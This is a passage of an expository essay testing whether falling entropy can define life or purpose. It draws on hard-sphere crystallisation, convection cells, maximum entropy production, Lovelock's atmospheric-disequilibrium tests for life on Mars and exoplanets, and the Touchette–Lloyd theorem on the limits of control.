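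Physicists have known for decades that such spheres crystallise. Wang, Dhumal and colleagues (2025) recount the history in *Frenkel's entropy-exchange mechanism in monodisperse, nearly hard-sphere colloids*. Kirkwood and Monroe predicted a melting point in 1941, and Alder and Wainwright traced the fluid and the solid in computer simulations between 1957 and 1960. In 1968 Hoover and Ree worked out that the spheres form a fluid when they fill less than 49.4 per cent of the volume and a crystal when they fill more than 54.5 per cent, with the two coexisting in between. Pusey and van Megen found the same sequence in 1986 in a colloid, a suspension of tiny particles in a liquid. The result was controversial at first because it seemed to mean that the more ordered crystal had the higher entropy, which is in fact the case at high enough density.

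The lecture notes *Soft Condensed Matter (Materia Condensata Soffice)* explain how crowded spheres can gain entropy by forming a lattice. In a crowded fluid, a sphere can hardly move unless many of its neighbours move too, so far fewer arrangements are possible than the disorder suggests. A lattice packs the same spheres more efficiently and leaves each one more room to rattle around its own site. The spheres lose entropy because they can no longer be anywhere in the box, but when the box is crowded enough they gain more from the extra room to rattle. Frenkel (1999), in *Entropy-driven phase transitions*, makes the general point that visible order can increase together with microscopic disorder.

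This exchange is surprisingly hard to observe in simulations. When perfectly hard spheres start as a fluid at a density where fluid and crystal should coexist, they usually either stay fluid or crystallise completely. By one estimate that Wang and colleagues cite, about a million particles would need some 300 million years to separate into two lasting phases on their own. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated two million spheres that were very slightly soft, which gave each a little more room to move, and scattered small crystal seeds through the fluid. Regions of fluid and crystal then appeared side by side, and as the spheres became harder, the results approached the known values for perfectly hard ones. Because of the seeds, this was not crystallisation from scratch, but the simulations included no attraction or gravity that could have produced the order instead.

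*Enthalpy versus entropy* dissents, concluding that enthalpy drives the ordering at constant pressure. Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether volume or pressure is held fixed. In a sealed box, a fluid compressed past 54.5 per cent gains entropy when it crystallises. Under a piston at constant pressure, the crystal takes up less space than the fluid did, so the piston does work on the spheres and heat leaves. Each sphere then loses about 1.7 bits of entropy, based on the standard value for the pressure at which the two phases coexist. The entropy criterion therefore classes the same crystal as purposeful if it grows under a piston and purposeless if it grows in a sealed box, although the piston presumably doesn't give the spheres a purpose.

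A defender can fairly reply that the criterion was always about entropy rather than visible order. But the proposal owes much of its appeal to the thought that purposeful things bring order. If we have to disregard the order we can see and measure entropy changes with a calorimeter, it is less clear why those measurements should be evidence of purpose.

### A pan of oil

Ice stays ordered after heat stops flowing, as long as its surroundings stay cold, but what Prigogine called dissipative structures vanish when the flow of energy stops. Kauffman (2020), in *Answering Schrödinger's "What Is Life?"*, gives whirlpools, hurricanes, Jupiter's Great Red Spot and the Bénard cell, the standard laboratory example, as dissipative structures.

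To make one, heat a shallow pan of oil slowly from below. At first, the oil stays still and heat passes upward by conduction, as molecules jostle their neighbours. The oil at the bottom is now warmer than the oil above it, and therefore lighter. If a small blob of it drifts upward, it enters cooler, denser oil, and buoyancy pushes it further up. Two things work against the blob: viscosity slows it, and its extra heat leaks into the oil around it. The Rayleigh number compares the push with the resistance:

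Ra = gαΔTd³ / (νκ).

Here g is gravitational acceleration, α is how much the oil expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference between bottom and top, and d is the depth. In the denominator, ν is the kinematic viscosity and κ is how quickly heat spreads through the oil. For a layer between two rigid plates, small drifts die away when Ra is below about 1,700 and grow when it is above.

Warm oil can't rise everywhere at once, because other oil has to come down to replace it. The layer therefore splits into cells. In the hexagonal pattern, oil rises in the middle of each cell, spreads out at the top, cools, and sinks along the edges that the cell shares with its neighbours. The cells can also take the form of long parallel rolls, and Kauffman notes that changing the shape of the pan changes the pattern. (In very thin layers with an open surface, differences in surface tension do much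 of the driving, and this was probably true of the hexagons that Henri Bénard reported in 1900.)

Patterns of this kind do not appear close to equilibrium. Prigogine showed in the 1940s that a system slightly out of equilibrium, held under fixed conditions, settles into the steady state that produces the least entropy and returns to it after a small disturbance. Far from equilibrium, this result no longer holds, and a chance fluctuation can grow until it spreads through the whole layer. The direction in which a particular roll turns may depend on the fluctuation that started it.

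The oil's entropy balance looks much like an organism's. Suppose 10 watts of heat enter at the bottom at 330 kelvin and leave at the top at 300. The heat brings in 10/330, or 0.0303 joules per kelvin of entropy each second, and carries out 10/300, or 0.0333. The layer produces the difference of 0.0030 and exports all of it, so its own entropy stays constant and the pattern persists. Under the loosened version of the criterion, anything that stays organised by exporting entropy has a purpose, so the oil would have one.

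Under the strict version, the test is whether the oil's entropy falls when the cells form, and the pattern of the flow hardly affects the result. If 100 grams of oil circulates at a millimetre per second, its kinetic energy is 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Letting the flow die away into heat at 300 kelvin would raise entropy by less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per kelvin, so the order of the flow reduces entropy by roughly that amount. Warming the same oil by a hundredth of a degree raises its entropy by about 40 million times as much. The sign of the total change therefore depends on whether the oil ends up slightly warmer or cooler on average.

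The 1943 definition of activity does exclude the oil, because the stove drives the flow directly. Oddly, it excludes this self-organising pattern but admits a cup of coffee left on a desk. Kauffman's criterion is instead whether a system builds the conditions that direct its own energy flow. The oil relies on the pan for those conditions, whereas a living cell does work to build its own membranes and enzymes, which then direct the energy that builds more of them. This difference is promising, but it concerns what a system constructs and would hold whether entropy rose or fell.

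### Swenson's law of maximum entropy production

Rod Swenson accepts that the convection cells in a pan of oil are directed toward an end, where most people would take them as a reason to drop the idea that entropy defines purpose. His work belongs to ecological psychology, which studies perception and action as part of a single system of organism and environment. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami (2025) describe and then criticise his position in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*.

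Under the second law, total entropy rises, but the law does not determine which of several paths a system will take. Swenson's law of maximum entropy production is meant to determine this. According to it, a system will take whichever available path "maximizes the entropy at the fastest possible rate given the constraints". Swenson often illustrates the law with a warm cabin in the snow. Heat seeps out through the walls, but if somebody opens a window, most of it leaves that way. Ordered flow can carry heat faster than conduction, so on this account order appears because it speeds up entropy production. Swenson applies the law to every structure, living or not, that maintains itself through a flow of energy, and quotes Rudolf Clausius's remark that the universe "strives" to increase its entropy.

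Worley ties purpose to a local fall in entropy, while Swenson ties it to the rise in total entropy. The two changes are physically compatible, but Worley and Swenson disagree about which is the goal and which is the side effect.

Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2020) apply the same principle to the origin of life in *A Thermodynamic Approach towards the Question "What is Cellular Life?"*. In their version, the mode of flow that produces the most entropy prevails, whether the system is inanimate or alive. They compare self-replicating molecules to convection and suggest the name "chemical convection". They note that each round of copying doubles the number of copies, and so the entropy they produce, while a convection cell carries the same heat on every turn. Cells in a barren environment survive by switching their reactions off. Maximum entropy production does not explain this, so the paper adds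 a second principle, a protective mechanism based on equilibrium thermodynamics.

Even for a pan of oil, the law holds under some kinds of heating and fails under others. Suppose convection doubles the heat the oil carries for a given temperature difference. If thermostats hold the bottom at 330 kelvin and the top at 300, the heat flow rises from 10 watts to 20 and the oil produces twice as much entropy, as the law predicts. If an electric heater supplies a steady 10 watts instead, the oil still starts to convect, but convection cools the bottom of the pan to about 315 kelvin, and entropy production in the oil falls from 0.0030 to 0.0016 joules per kelvin per second.

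Swenson could widen the boundary to include the heater. Then 10 watts of electricity end up as heat at 300 kelvin, and total entropy production is 0.033 joules per kelvin per second whether the oil moves or not. This case would no longer contradict the law, but the law would give no reason to expect convection. Froese and colleagues count the choice of boundary among the law's unsolved problems, and Worley's criterion has much the same problem with "outputs".

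Published simulations give the law mixed support. Robert Endres found in 2017 that in some systems with several possible steady states, the one that produces the most entropy is more likely. But when Stuart Bartlett and Nathaniel Virgo simulated a convecting fluid in 2016, with boundaries that let both the heat flow and the temperature difference vary, the fluid did not settle where entropy production was highest. Supercooled water also seems to conflict with the law, since it can stay liquid for a very long time even though freezing would raise entropy faster. The phrase "given the constraints" allows for this, because the energy needed to form a crystal's surface blocks freezing. But if any obstacle can count as a constraint after the event, it is hard to see what observation would refute the law.

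Living things are the hardest case for the claim that systems dissipate energy by the fastest available route. An animal that released its stored energy as fast as possible would die, and a hibernating bear survives by releasing it slowly. Swenson accepts that organisms can hold back from the fastest local route. They use stored energy and information to reach sources of energy that are distant in space or time, and Swenson calls this intentionality "life's central distinguishing feature". Froese and colleagues reply that faster dissipation next month cannot make a system take a slower path now unless something in the system already represents or stores the fact that the slower path leads there. The origin of this ability is what needed explaining.

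### Beads in oil and driven matter

Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues have looked for goal-like behaviour in non-living systems. In one experiment, metal beads lie in a shallow dish of oil below a high-voltage electrode. The beads link into branching chains that carry charge to a grounded electrode. The chains sway and travel, and they can rejoin after being broken. Over time they tend toward arrangements that carry more current, which at the same voltage produces more heat and entropy.

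This is the best evidence for Swenson's view, because recovery from damage is one reason people ascribe goals to animals. But electrical forces between beads can explain each movement, and the higher current may be a by-product of the shapes those forces favour. The work is also difficult to extend to organisms. De Bari and colleagues themselves ask how to tell which part of an animal's total entropy production comes from walking and which from perception or metabolism.

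In a 2013 paper on self-replication, the physicist Jeremy England reached a related idea from statistical mechanics. He started from the fact that the more entropy a process produces, the harder it is to reverse. If copies form at rate g and fall apart at rate δ, making each copy must produce total entropy of at least k ln(g/δ). England applied the formula to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to decay, for which the minimum is about 10.5k, or 15 bits. A replicator gains nothing just by producing more entropy than the minimum.

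England's later idea, dissipation-driven adaptation, goes further. It concerns particles in a warm bath that are driven by an outside source of energy, such as light or a vibrating field. Now and then the particles take up a shape that absorbs a lot of this energy, which then escapes as heat, making the change hard to undo. After many such changes, the particles may have a shape that looks designed to fit its surroundings. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated mixtures of reacting chemicals and found that some settled into rare states that were unusually well tuned to draw on the available energy.

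In England's equations, the likelihood of a final shape depends not only on dissipation but also on the shape's energy and how easily the particles can reach it. Heavy dissipation therefore favours a shape only if the other factors are roughly equal. Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes pressed this point in 2018 using models of molecular motors, circadian clocks and sensory adaptation. They found that, in some regimes, dissipating more power makes these systems work worse. If a motor in a cell can become less useful by producing more entropy, the rate of entropy production is a poor measure of how well it serves an end. England's theory may still explain how matter comes to look adapted without having goals.

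### Can a universal tendency be a goal?

Froese and colleagues have a more general objection to Swenson. If the goal of every flow structure is simply to produce entropy as fast as possible, and physics brings this about anyway, we could drop the goal from the explanation and predict exactly the same behaviour. They illustrate this with a man called Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. A process in his brain also triggers the climbing. If that process is sufficient by itself, it is unclear what his wanting adds.

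The complaint would also apply to Worley's criterion, because a physicist who had measured the fall in entropy would learn nothing more from being told that it was purposeful.

A reductionist might reply that a thing can still have effects when it is identified with something else. Temperature is a matter of how energetically molecules move, and a rise in temperature still melts ice. If wanting to climb is a process in Sid's brain, then wanting moves his legs because that process does. This seems a good answer for Sid, but it is a weaker defence of Swenson. The tendency Swenson describes belongs to hills and convection cells as much as to climbers, so it can't explain why only the climber seems to want anything. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023), try to account for the difference by separating processes that merely run down to an end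 state from those directed at a target.

Froese and colleagues turn their complaint into a test, which they call the participation criterion. If a behaviour is directed to an end, it must in principle be "distinguishable by measurement from one without end-directedness". They add that the difference can't rest on physical factors that already have a sufficient explanation of their own. This second requirement rules out even a target-seeking torpedo. The torpedo behaves measurably differently from one with a broken sensor, but its circuits completely explain the difference. Anyone who accepts the torpedo as purposeful, as the cyberneticians did, has reason to reject the criterion.

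Their own candidate is irruption theory, which Froese set out in *Irruption Theory* (2023). It rests on three axioms: an agent's motivations make a difference to its body, nobody can measure how they do so, and the body's physical state therefore doesn't fully determine what the agent does. From outside, the effect of a motivation would look like noise, a burst of unpredictable change that Froese calls an irruption. The body then has to amplify these bursts and settle into suitable behaviour, a process the theory explains in less detail. Critics of similar theories have pointed out that a random trigger is not obviously the agent's own.

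The theory's prediction about entropy has changed between versions of the same paper. In the first, *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami (2023) predicted that bodily processes have a higher entropy rate when a purpose is involved. In the November 2024 version, Froese and colleagues predict faster entropy production in the abstract, but suggest in the body that irruptions might slow the dissipation of energy by degrading its sources. The abstract of the 2025 version mentions only unpredictability. Entropy rate and entropy production are different quantities, and either can rise without the other. Entropy rate is the new uncertainty in a signal per unit of time, measured in bits, while entropy production is measured in joules per kelvin per second.

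The evidence so far is indirect. Froese and colleagues cite an association between conscious intention and fluctuations in neural activity, and a 2021 study in which Christopher Lynn and colleagues analysed brain scans for broken detailed balance. In a system at equilibrium, every change from one state to another happens as often as its reverse. Lynn and colleagues found that the brain comes close to this at rest and departs from it during demanding tasks, which implies more entropy production. But hard tasks involve more neural work whether or not irreducible purposes exist, so the finding is consistent with irruption theory and with most of its rivals. The scans also do not isolate any variability that physiology fails to explain.

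If the prediction were right, it would count against the claim that purposeful behaviour has to lower entropy within the system, though a defender could still look for lower entropy in the outputs. A person reaching for a glass might have more varied brain activity and still put a hand in the same place every time. In Froese's more recent account, only action raises entropy. According to a summary by Closer To Truth that Froese checked in February 2026, conscious perception "absorbs" variability and lowers local entropy. Since a rise and a fall can both now count as signs of a mind, researchers would have to specify in advance which one to expect and when. They might compare a deliberate finger movement with the same movement produced by stimulating a nerve, and check whether the deliberate one still shows extra variability after accounting for the effort of planning it.

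## The search for life on Mars: entropy reduction used as a test

In the 1960s NASA was planning to land instruments on Mars, and most of the proposed life-detection experiments looked for the chemistry of life on Earth. James Lovelock, a chemist whose work NASA was funding, objected that Martian organisms might have a quite different chemistry. In *A Physical Basis for Life Detection Experiments* (Lovelock, 1965), he proposed looking for physical signs that any living thing ought to produce. His first example was a salmon swimming upstream, which he wrote shows "a degree of purpose inconsistent with a random inorganic process". An observer can see this without knowing any biochemistry.

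Lovelock turned to entropy because he wanted something an instrument could measure. Drawing on Schrödinger and others, he classed life among the open systems that lower their entropy by taking in energy or matter and rejecting it in a degraded form. He knew this class was too wide, since it also includes flames and vortices. He wrote that life differed from these in its singularity, its persistence and the size of its entropy decrease.

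### Singularity, persistence and size

Lovelock used "singularity" to mean that life hardly ever starts by itself, whereas a vortex appears whenever conditions are right. This requirement excludes storms, as well as salt, which crystallises whenever brine dries out. But an instrument on Mars can't check how often something starts. Life would also no longer be singular if it turned out to begin easily on every wet planet, but nobody would conclude that bacteria were not alive.

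Persistence is a harder test to apply than it looks. According to Lovelock, vortices soon vanish, but Jupiter's Great Red Spot has lasted since at least the nineteenth century, far longer than any salmon lives. It seems fairer to compare the storm with life as a whole, which has lasted more than three billion years. But some diamonds are equally old, and some salt beds are hundreds of millions of years old. A crystal lasts because almost nothing happens to it, so Lovelock could exclude it for not being an open system, but that would not exclude the flames at Yanartaş in Turkey, where natural gas has been burning since antiquity. In *Thermodynamics and the recognition of alien biospheres*, however, Lovelock (1975) wrote that vortices, like living things, have recognisable forms, lifespans and histories.

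Size is the only physical quantity of the three, and it gives the wrong answer for thermodynamic entropy. Water loses about as much entropy when it freezes as the same weight of dry *E. coli* contains, and bacteria grown on sugar have hardly less entropy than the sugar did. The condition works much better if "size" means distance from chemical equilibrium. Ice and salt do not react with air, whereas sugar burns in it once ignited, releasing about 480 kilojoules of free energy per mole of carbon. Most of Lovelock's experiments tested for departures from chemical equilibrium or for patterns among molecules.

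### Looking for order

Lovelock listed several ways to search for order. A microphone could detect ordered sequences of sound, and a camera could detect objects that moved non-randomly or stood upright in unstable positions, as trees do. He thought a visual search would be fast and effective but too complex for the instruments of the time, and he considered chemical analysis more practical. A gas chromatograph separates the molecules in a heated sample and a mass spectrometer identifies them, so the two could be used together to search for ordered sequences.

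Lovelock illustrated this with two mixtures of alkanes, chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. One came from the Fischer–Tropsch process, an industrial method of making hydrocarbons from carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The amounts of each chain length closely followed a smooth Poisson curve, which he took to be the distribution expected at equilibrium. In the other mixture, from wool wax, the amounts departed widely from the curve, and among the longer chains every second length stood out.

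*Prebiotic Chemistry Insights for Dragonfly II* (2026) attributes a similar pattern in fatty acids to the way cells build them, two carbons at a time. But *Quantifying Building Blocks of Life in Planetary Analog Materials* (2026) reports more fatty acids with an even number of carbons than with an odd number in a lifeless imitation of the haze on Saturn's moon Titan, and concludes that this pattern alone cannot establish the fatty acids' origin.

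NASA's Curiosity rover has carried out much of Lovelock's chemical experiment on Mars, heating samples and analysing the gases they give off. It found organic molecules, although *Mission Overview and Scientific Contributions from the Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover* notes that such molecules can form without life or arrive on meteorites. In 2025 researchers reported alkanes with 10 to 12 carbons in Martian mudstone and suggested they might be the remains of fatty acids, but three neighbouring chain lengths are too few to show much of a pattern.

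A modern version of the wool-wax comparison also raises a problem for anyone who equates life with low Shannon entropy. In *Molecular diversity as a biosignature*, Yoffe, Klenner and colleagues (2025) compared the relative amounts of different amino acids in microbes, sediments, fossils, meteorites and laboratory mixtures. They measured only how evenly the amounts were spread, not which molecules were present. For a given number of amino acids, Shannon entropy is highest when the amounts are equal. Ten amino acids in equal amounts have an entropy of 3.3 bits, while a mixture with 91 per cent of one and 1 per cent of each of the other nine has 0.7 bits.

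Amino acids were more evenly distributed in the living samples than in the lifeless ones, so a rule that life lowers entropy would have failed on them. Lifeless chemistry makes mostly small, simple amino acids, whereas cells need a broad range of them for proteins. Fatty acids showed the reverse pattern, because membranes need only a few chain lengths. Evenness separated living from lifeless amino-acid samples with about 90 per cent accuracy or better, where guessing would score 50, but heat and age made some biological samples hard to classify. The method works because Yoffe and colleagues know what cells use each kind of molecule for.

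### Looking for things that should react

Lovelock's other experiments tested for chemical disequilibrium, in which substances that tend to react with each other are present together. In one, a lander would heat two equal samples of soil, the first in the planet's air and the second in an inert gas such as argon. Any change within the soil would affect both samples equally, so extra heat from the first would mean the soil was reacting with the air. When colleagues in Houston tried this on Earth, a few milligrams of soil gave off a large burst of heat.

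Dian Hitchcock, who worked for the engineering company Hamilton Standard under a NASA contract, developed the argument with Lovelock. A progress letter from Hitchcock (1965) describes two joint projects, one to construct measures of order in physical and chemical data and the other to work out what an atmosphere's composition could reveal about life.

Hitchcock and Lovelock (1967) considered whether lifeless soil could pass the heating test. They admitted that sulphide rocks burn in air, but said that these rocks ignite at a different temperature and that life probably produced some of them. They then argued that if life can be defined by its "entropy reducing function", a difference in free energy between soil and air should always count as prima facie evidence of life. This is circular, because the burning rocks are a reason to doubt that entropy reduction can define life.

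The geologist I. R. Kaplan made the objection more concrete in a comment printed with the 1975 paper. Some meteorites contain Epsom salt and other oxidised minerals alongside troilite, an iron sulphide that forms without oxygen. These minerals are out of equilibrium with one another, yet Kaplan was confident that nothing had lived where the meteorites came from.

### Methane and oxygen

A soil test could also miss life if the lander came down in a barren spot. Winds mix an atmosphere, so one sample of it represents the whole planet. Hitchcock and Lovelock therefore asked whether someone who knew only the composition of Earth's air could tell that Earth has life.

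Their best evidence was methane. Air is 21 per cent oxygen and at the time contained about 1.5 parts per million of methane, which oxygen destroys in the upper atmosphere. They estimated that a methane molecule lasts at most 1,000 years. To keep the amount steady, the surface would have to release about a billion molecules per square centimetre every second. Destroying that much methane would use up oxygen at least a hundred times faster than sunlight could supply it by splitting water. Something must be replacing both gases, and they knew of no process without life that could do this. The modern estimate for methane's lifetime is about ten years, which makes the argument stronger.

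This argument grew out of a claim about entropy, but it depends on comparing the air with a model of a lifeless planet and doesn't require measuring a fall in entropy. Hitchcock and Lovelock said so, and admitted that scientists could not yet build a trustworthy model.

In 1967 Hitchcock and Lovelock had too little data to say whether Mars had life, but they argued that even sparse life should be detectable because Mars has so little atmosphere for it to alter. If the atmosphere matched what lifeless chemistry predicts, landing instruments to look for microbes would therefore be much less promising. By 1975 Lovelock thought the atmospheres of Mars and the other planets apart from Earth did match, though he allowed that sparse or buried life could go undetected. The two Viking landers tested Martian soil the following year and found no convincing evidence of life.

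The 1975 paper also changed what counts as low entropy. Lovelock suggested replacing "decrease their entropy" with "increase their information", and defined information as

I = S₀ − S,

where S is the system's entropy and S₀ is the entropy it would have at equilibrium. On this definition entropy does not have to be falling. A healthy adult in a steady state has a large I, which removes one difficulty for the entropy criterion, but so does a stick of dynamite on a shelf. Lovelock also drew the boundary of the living system at the top of the atmosphere, comparing the air to a snail's shell.

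### Measuring the disequilibrium

Researchers now express the distance from equilibrium as available free energy, the most useful work that the chemicals could do by reacting. Krissansen-Totton, Bergsman and Catling (2015), in *On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres*, calculated it as

Φ = G(observed) − G(equilibrium),

where G is the Gibbs free energy, which falls as total entropy rises. A computer program finds the equilibrium by rearranging the atoms into whatever mixture has the lowest G.

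| Atmosphere | Available free energy (joules per mole of atmosphere) |
|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.001 |
| Venus | 0.06 |
| Titan, without its lakes | 1.2 |
| Earth, air only | 1.5 |
| Mars | 136 |
| Earth, air and ocean | 2,326 |

If we count only air, Mars is about 90 times further from equilibrium than Earth. Sunlight splits its carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and oxygen, which recombine slowly because Martian air lacks the catalysts that speed the reaction on Venus. Martian air is also so thin that sunlight noticeably changes its composition.

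Earth ranks first only if the boundary includes the ocean. Nitrogen, oxygen and water would react until the ocean became dilute nitric acid, with a pH of about 1.7. Lovelock had estimated the free energy at 55,000 joules per mole, probably by assuming that all the oxygen would be used up. Krissansen-Totton and colleagues left out the crust because telescopes can't measure it on distant planets, but including it would raise Earth's figure by several orders of magnitude.

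Methane and oxygen together are the best evidence for life, but they account for only 1.3 of the 2,326 joules of Earth's disequilibrium, less than a tenth of 1 per cent. This evidence is convincing because methane disappears so quickly that something must keep replacing it.

Life can also reduce disequilibrium. In *When is chemical disequilibrium in Earth-like planetary atmospheres a biosignature*, Wogan and Catling (2019) modelled Earth before life, when volcanoes released hydrogen and carbon monoxide into air rich in carbon dioxide. They calculated an available free energy of 62 joules per mole with today's volcanic activity, and 1,555 with nine times that activity. Adding microbes that live on these gases, including methanogens, which consume hydrogen, lowered the first figure to 30. The first living things probably moved Earth closer to equilibrium by consuming these gases.

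Wogan and Catling distinguish "edible" disequilibrium, which microbes can easily use, from "inedible" disequilibrium, which they leave unused because the reactions are too hard to start. A large edible disequilibrium suggests that no life is there to use it. Microbes on Earth can live on carbon monoxide and oxygen, so Mars's disequilibrium of 136 joules is evidence against a large population at the surface. Earth's nitrogen and oxygen are inedible, perhaps because no enzyme can start the reaction. The rule has exceptions, since a shortage of nutrients could keep microbes from using up an edible disequilibrium.

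### Lifeless imitations

Astronomers still use the method for planets around other stars. *Detecting habitable exoplanet atmospheres with LIFE, the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets* (2026) calls disequilibrium the strongest combination of signs and says no single molecule would be convincing. Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026), in *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)*, agree that methane and oxygen together would be very hard to explain without life, but list many ways lifeless planets could produce one or the other. For example, sunlight can split water high in the atmosphere and leave oxygen behind when the lighter hydrogen escapes to space. Volcanoes on some planets could release methane, but they would probably also release carbon monoxide, which would reveal the methane's source.

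The method can also miss life. Oxygen destroys methane so efficiently that a telescope might fail to detect methane on an exact copy of modern Earth. Both gases may have been scarce for about a billion years in the middle of Earth's history. Arney and colleagues think that overlooking life on planets like Earth in that period may be a bigger problem than false alarms.

Kaplan pointed out in 1975 that the rate at which gases are produced is more informative than the amount present, but that astronomers would be able to measure only the amount. Some researchers now try to infer the rate. *Toward Inferring the Surface Fluxes of Biosignature Gases on Rocky Exoplanets* (2026) counts methane as a sign of life if the surface releases more than reactions between water and rock could supply and volcanoes are not a likely source. This test still depends on knowing which processes can occur on lifeless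 planets, and *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) points out that nobody has a complete list of those processes.

A test like this can be useful even if it has exceptions. Doctors can use fever to detect infection, although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Similarly, a large, lasting disequilibrium that no known lifeless process explains is good evidence of life, even though early microbes reduced disequilibrium and some lifeless meteorites are in disequilibrium. But the entropy criterion was proposed as a definition, and a definition can't have such exceptions.

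The test also detects life rather than purpose. Earth's oxygen is a by-product of photosynthesis, and a bacterium that releases it need not aim to change the air. Soil can pass the heating test for a thousand years or more after everything in it has died. Even for detecting a civilisation, which would have many purposes, Lovelock suggested looking for chlorofluorocarbons, gases that people made for refrigerators and spray cans. An astronomer who found them could infer that somebody had built a chemical industry, but most of the gas would have reached the atmosphere through leaks and discarded cans.

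## Earplugs, headphones and thermostats: order with and without measurement

A refrigerator's thermostat measures the temperature inside and switches the compressor on or off accordingly, but nothing in the machine regulates the gas that leaks from its pipes. This difference suggests a repair to the entropy criterion. Perhaps behaviour that lowers entropy is purposeful if it uses a measurement to do so, and merely orderly otherwise.

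Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones are a convenient pair for testing this idea because both reduce the variety of sound that reaches the ear. Foam earplugs muffle all incoming sound. Headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy through a speaker, so the two waves largely cancel. Entropy here means the Shannon entropy of the sound pressure at the eardrum, which measures how uncertain that pressure is from one moment to the next.

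Suppose the pressure outside is equally likely to be at any of 64 evenly spaced levels, which is an entropy of 6 bits. Earplugs that cut every pressure to a quarter squeeze these into 16 levels, or 4 bits, so they remove 2 bits without measuring anything. Headphones with no padding measure which of eight equal bands the pressure falls in, which gives them 3 bits of information, and subtract the middle value of that band. This leaves eight levels at the ear, so the headphones remove 3 bits when the power is on and none when it is off.

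### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd first published a general limit on what measurement can add in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved it again by a simpler route. Their setting has three random variables. X is the state of a system at the start, A is the action that a controller takes, and Y is the state of the system afterwards, which can depend on X, on A and on chance. The theorem is

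ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X;A).

- ΔH is H(X) − H(Y), the fall in the system's entropy.
- I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, H(X) − H(X|A). It is the number of bits that knowing the action removes from the uncertainty about the starting state. A controller is blind if this is zero and sighted if it is positive.
- ΔH(best blind) is the largest fall that any blind controller could achieve with the same actions, given whichever starting distribution suits it best.

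Engineers call blind control "open-loop", and Touchette and Lloyd give a throttle and a hand brake as examples. The blind term is 2 bits for the earplugs, which gather no information, and zero for the unpadded headphones, whose microphone gathers 3 bits. Headphones with the same microphone and padding as good as the earplugs could remove 5 bits and leave 1.

To prove the theorem, sort all the occasions on which a sighted controller acts by the action it took. On the occasions when it took a particular action a, it did exactly what a blind controller that always does a would have done. Only the distribution of starting states is different. A blind controller can't remove more than ΔH(best blind) from any distribution, so H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − ΔH(best blind). Averaging over the actions gives the same inequality for H(Y|A) and H(X|A). Forgetting which action the controller took can only add uncertainty,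 so H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y|A), and therefore

H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH(best blind).

Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A).

A controller can reach the limit, as a simple example with a coin shows. The coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can either turn it over or leave it alone. Always turning it over, or always leaving it alone, leaves 1 bit of entropy. A controller that looks first, and turns the coin over only if it shows tails, uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. If it misreads the coin one time in ten, it has only 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

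Later work has applied the same approach to much larger systems. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) treats control as reducing uncertainty about a system, given its sensor readings and actuator actions, and uses this to reduce drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

Feedback can also be effective when entropy is not falling. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic equation whose values vary irregularly. From step 50 to step 150, a feedback controller held the values near a point they would otherwise have left, and the instability returned as soon as the controller was switched off. Once the values had settled, their entropy had little further to fall, but the controller still had to keep correcting them. The same is true of a thermostat in a room that has reached the right temperature, so its effect can only be seen by comparing the room with the same room without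 a thermostat.

### A guessing game

A small game illustrates the theorem's limits. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. If they don't, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

A blind player can do no better than to enter the same string every time, say 11111. The output is then 00000 two times in 32 and never 11111, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who can see the first few bits of the computer's string copies those and fills in the rest with 1s. With two bits visible, for example, four of the 32 strings produce a match. The output is then 00000 with probability 5/32 and each of 27 other strings with probability 1/32, so its entropy is

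(5/32) × log₂(32/5) + (27/32) × 5 ≈ 4.64 bits.

| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | certain | 0 | 5 |

The blind term in the theorem is the most uncertainty a blind player can remove, across all starting distributions. For this game it is 1 bit, not the blind player's 0.06 bits. Suppose the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, with equal chances. Entering 11111 would turn both into 00000 and remove 1 bit of uncertainty. No blind player can remove more than that from any starting distribution.

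The theorem needs this baseline, even though it looks too generous. Suppose a wrong guess instead makes the computer output one of the 31 other strings at random, and everybody knows that the computer's string is one of two candidates. A player who sees which one it is removes the 1 bit of uncertainty, using 1 bit of information. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, which leaves 3.48 bits of uncertainty in the output, so the best blind reduction from this start is −2.48 bits. If that were the baseline, the theorem would limit the sighted player to a reduction of at most −1.48 bits. The true baseline is zero, which a blind player achieves when there is only one candidate.

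In the original game, removing more than 1 bit therefore proves that the player used information about the string. Removing less proves nothing under this theorem, so a player who peeked at three of the five bits would go undetected. (Anyone who knows that all 32 strings were equally likely can use 0.06 bits as the baseline instead and detect even a one-bit peek, but they can't then use the theorem's formula to calculate how much the player saw.) Even above the 1-bit limit, the theorem may greatly underestimate the information used. A player who sees four bits removes 2.17 bits of uncertainty, which implies that they used at least 1.17 bits of information. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player removes all 4 bits of uncertainty, and the estimate rises to 3 bits.

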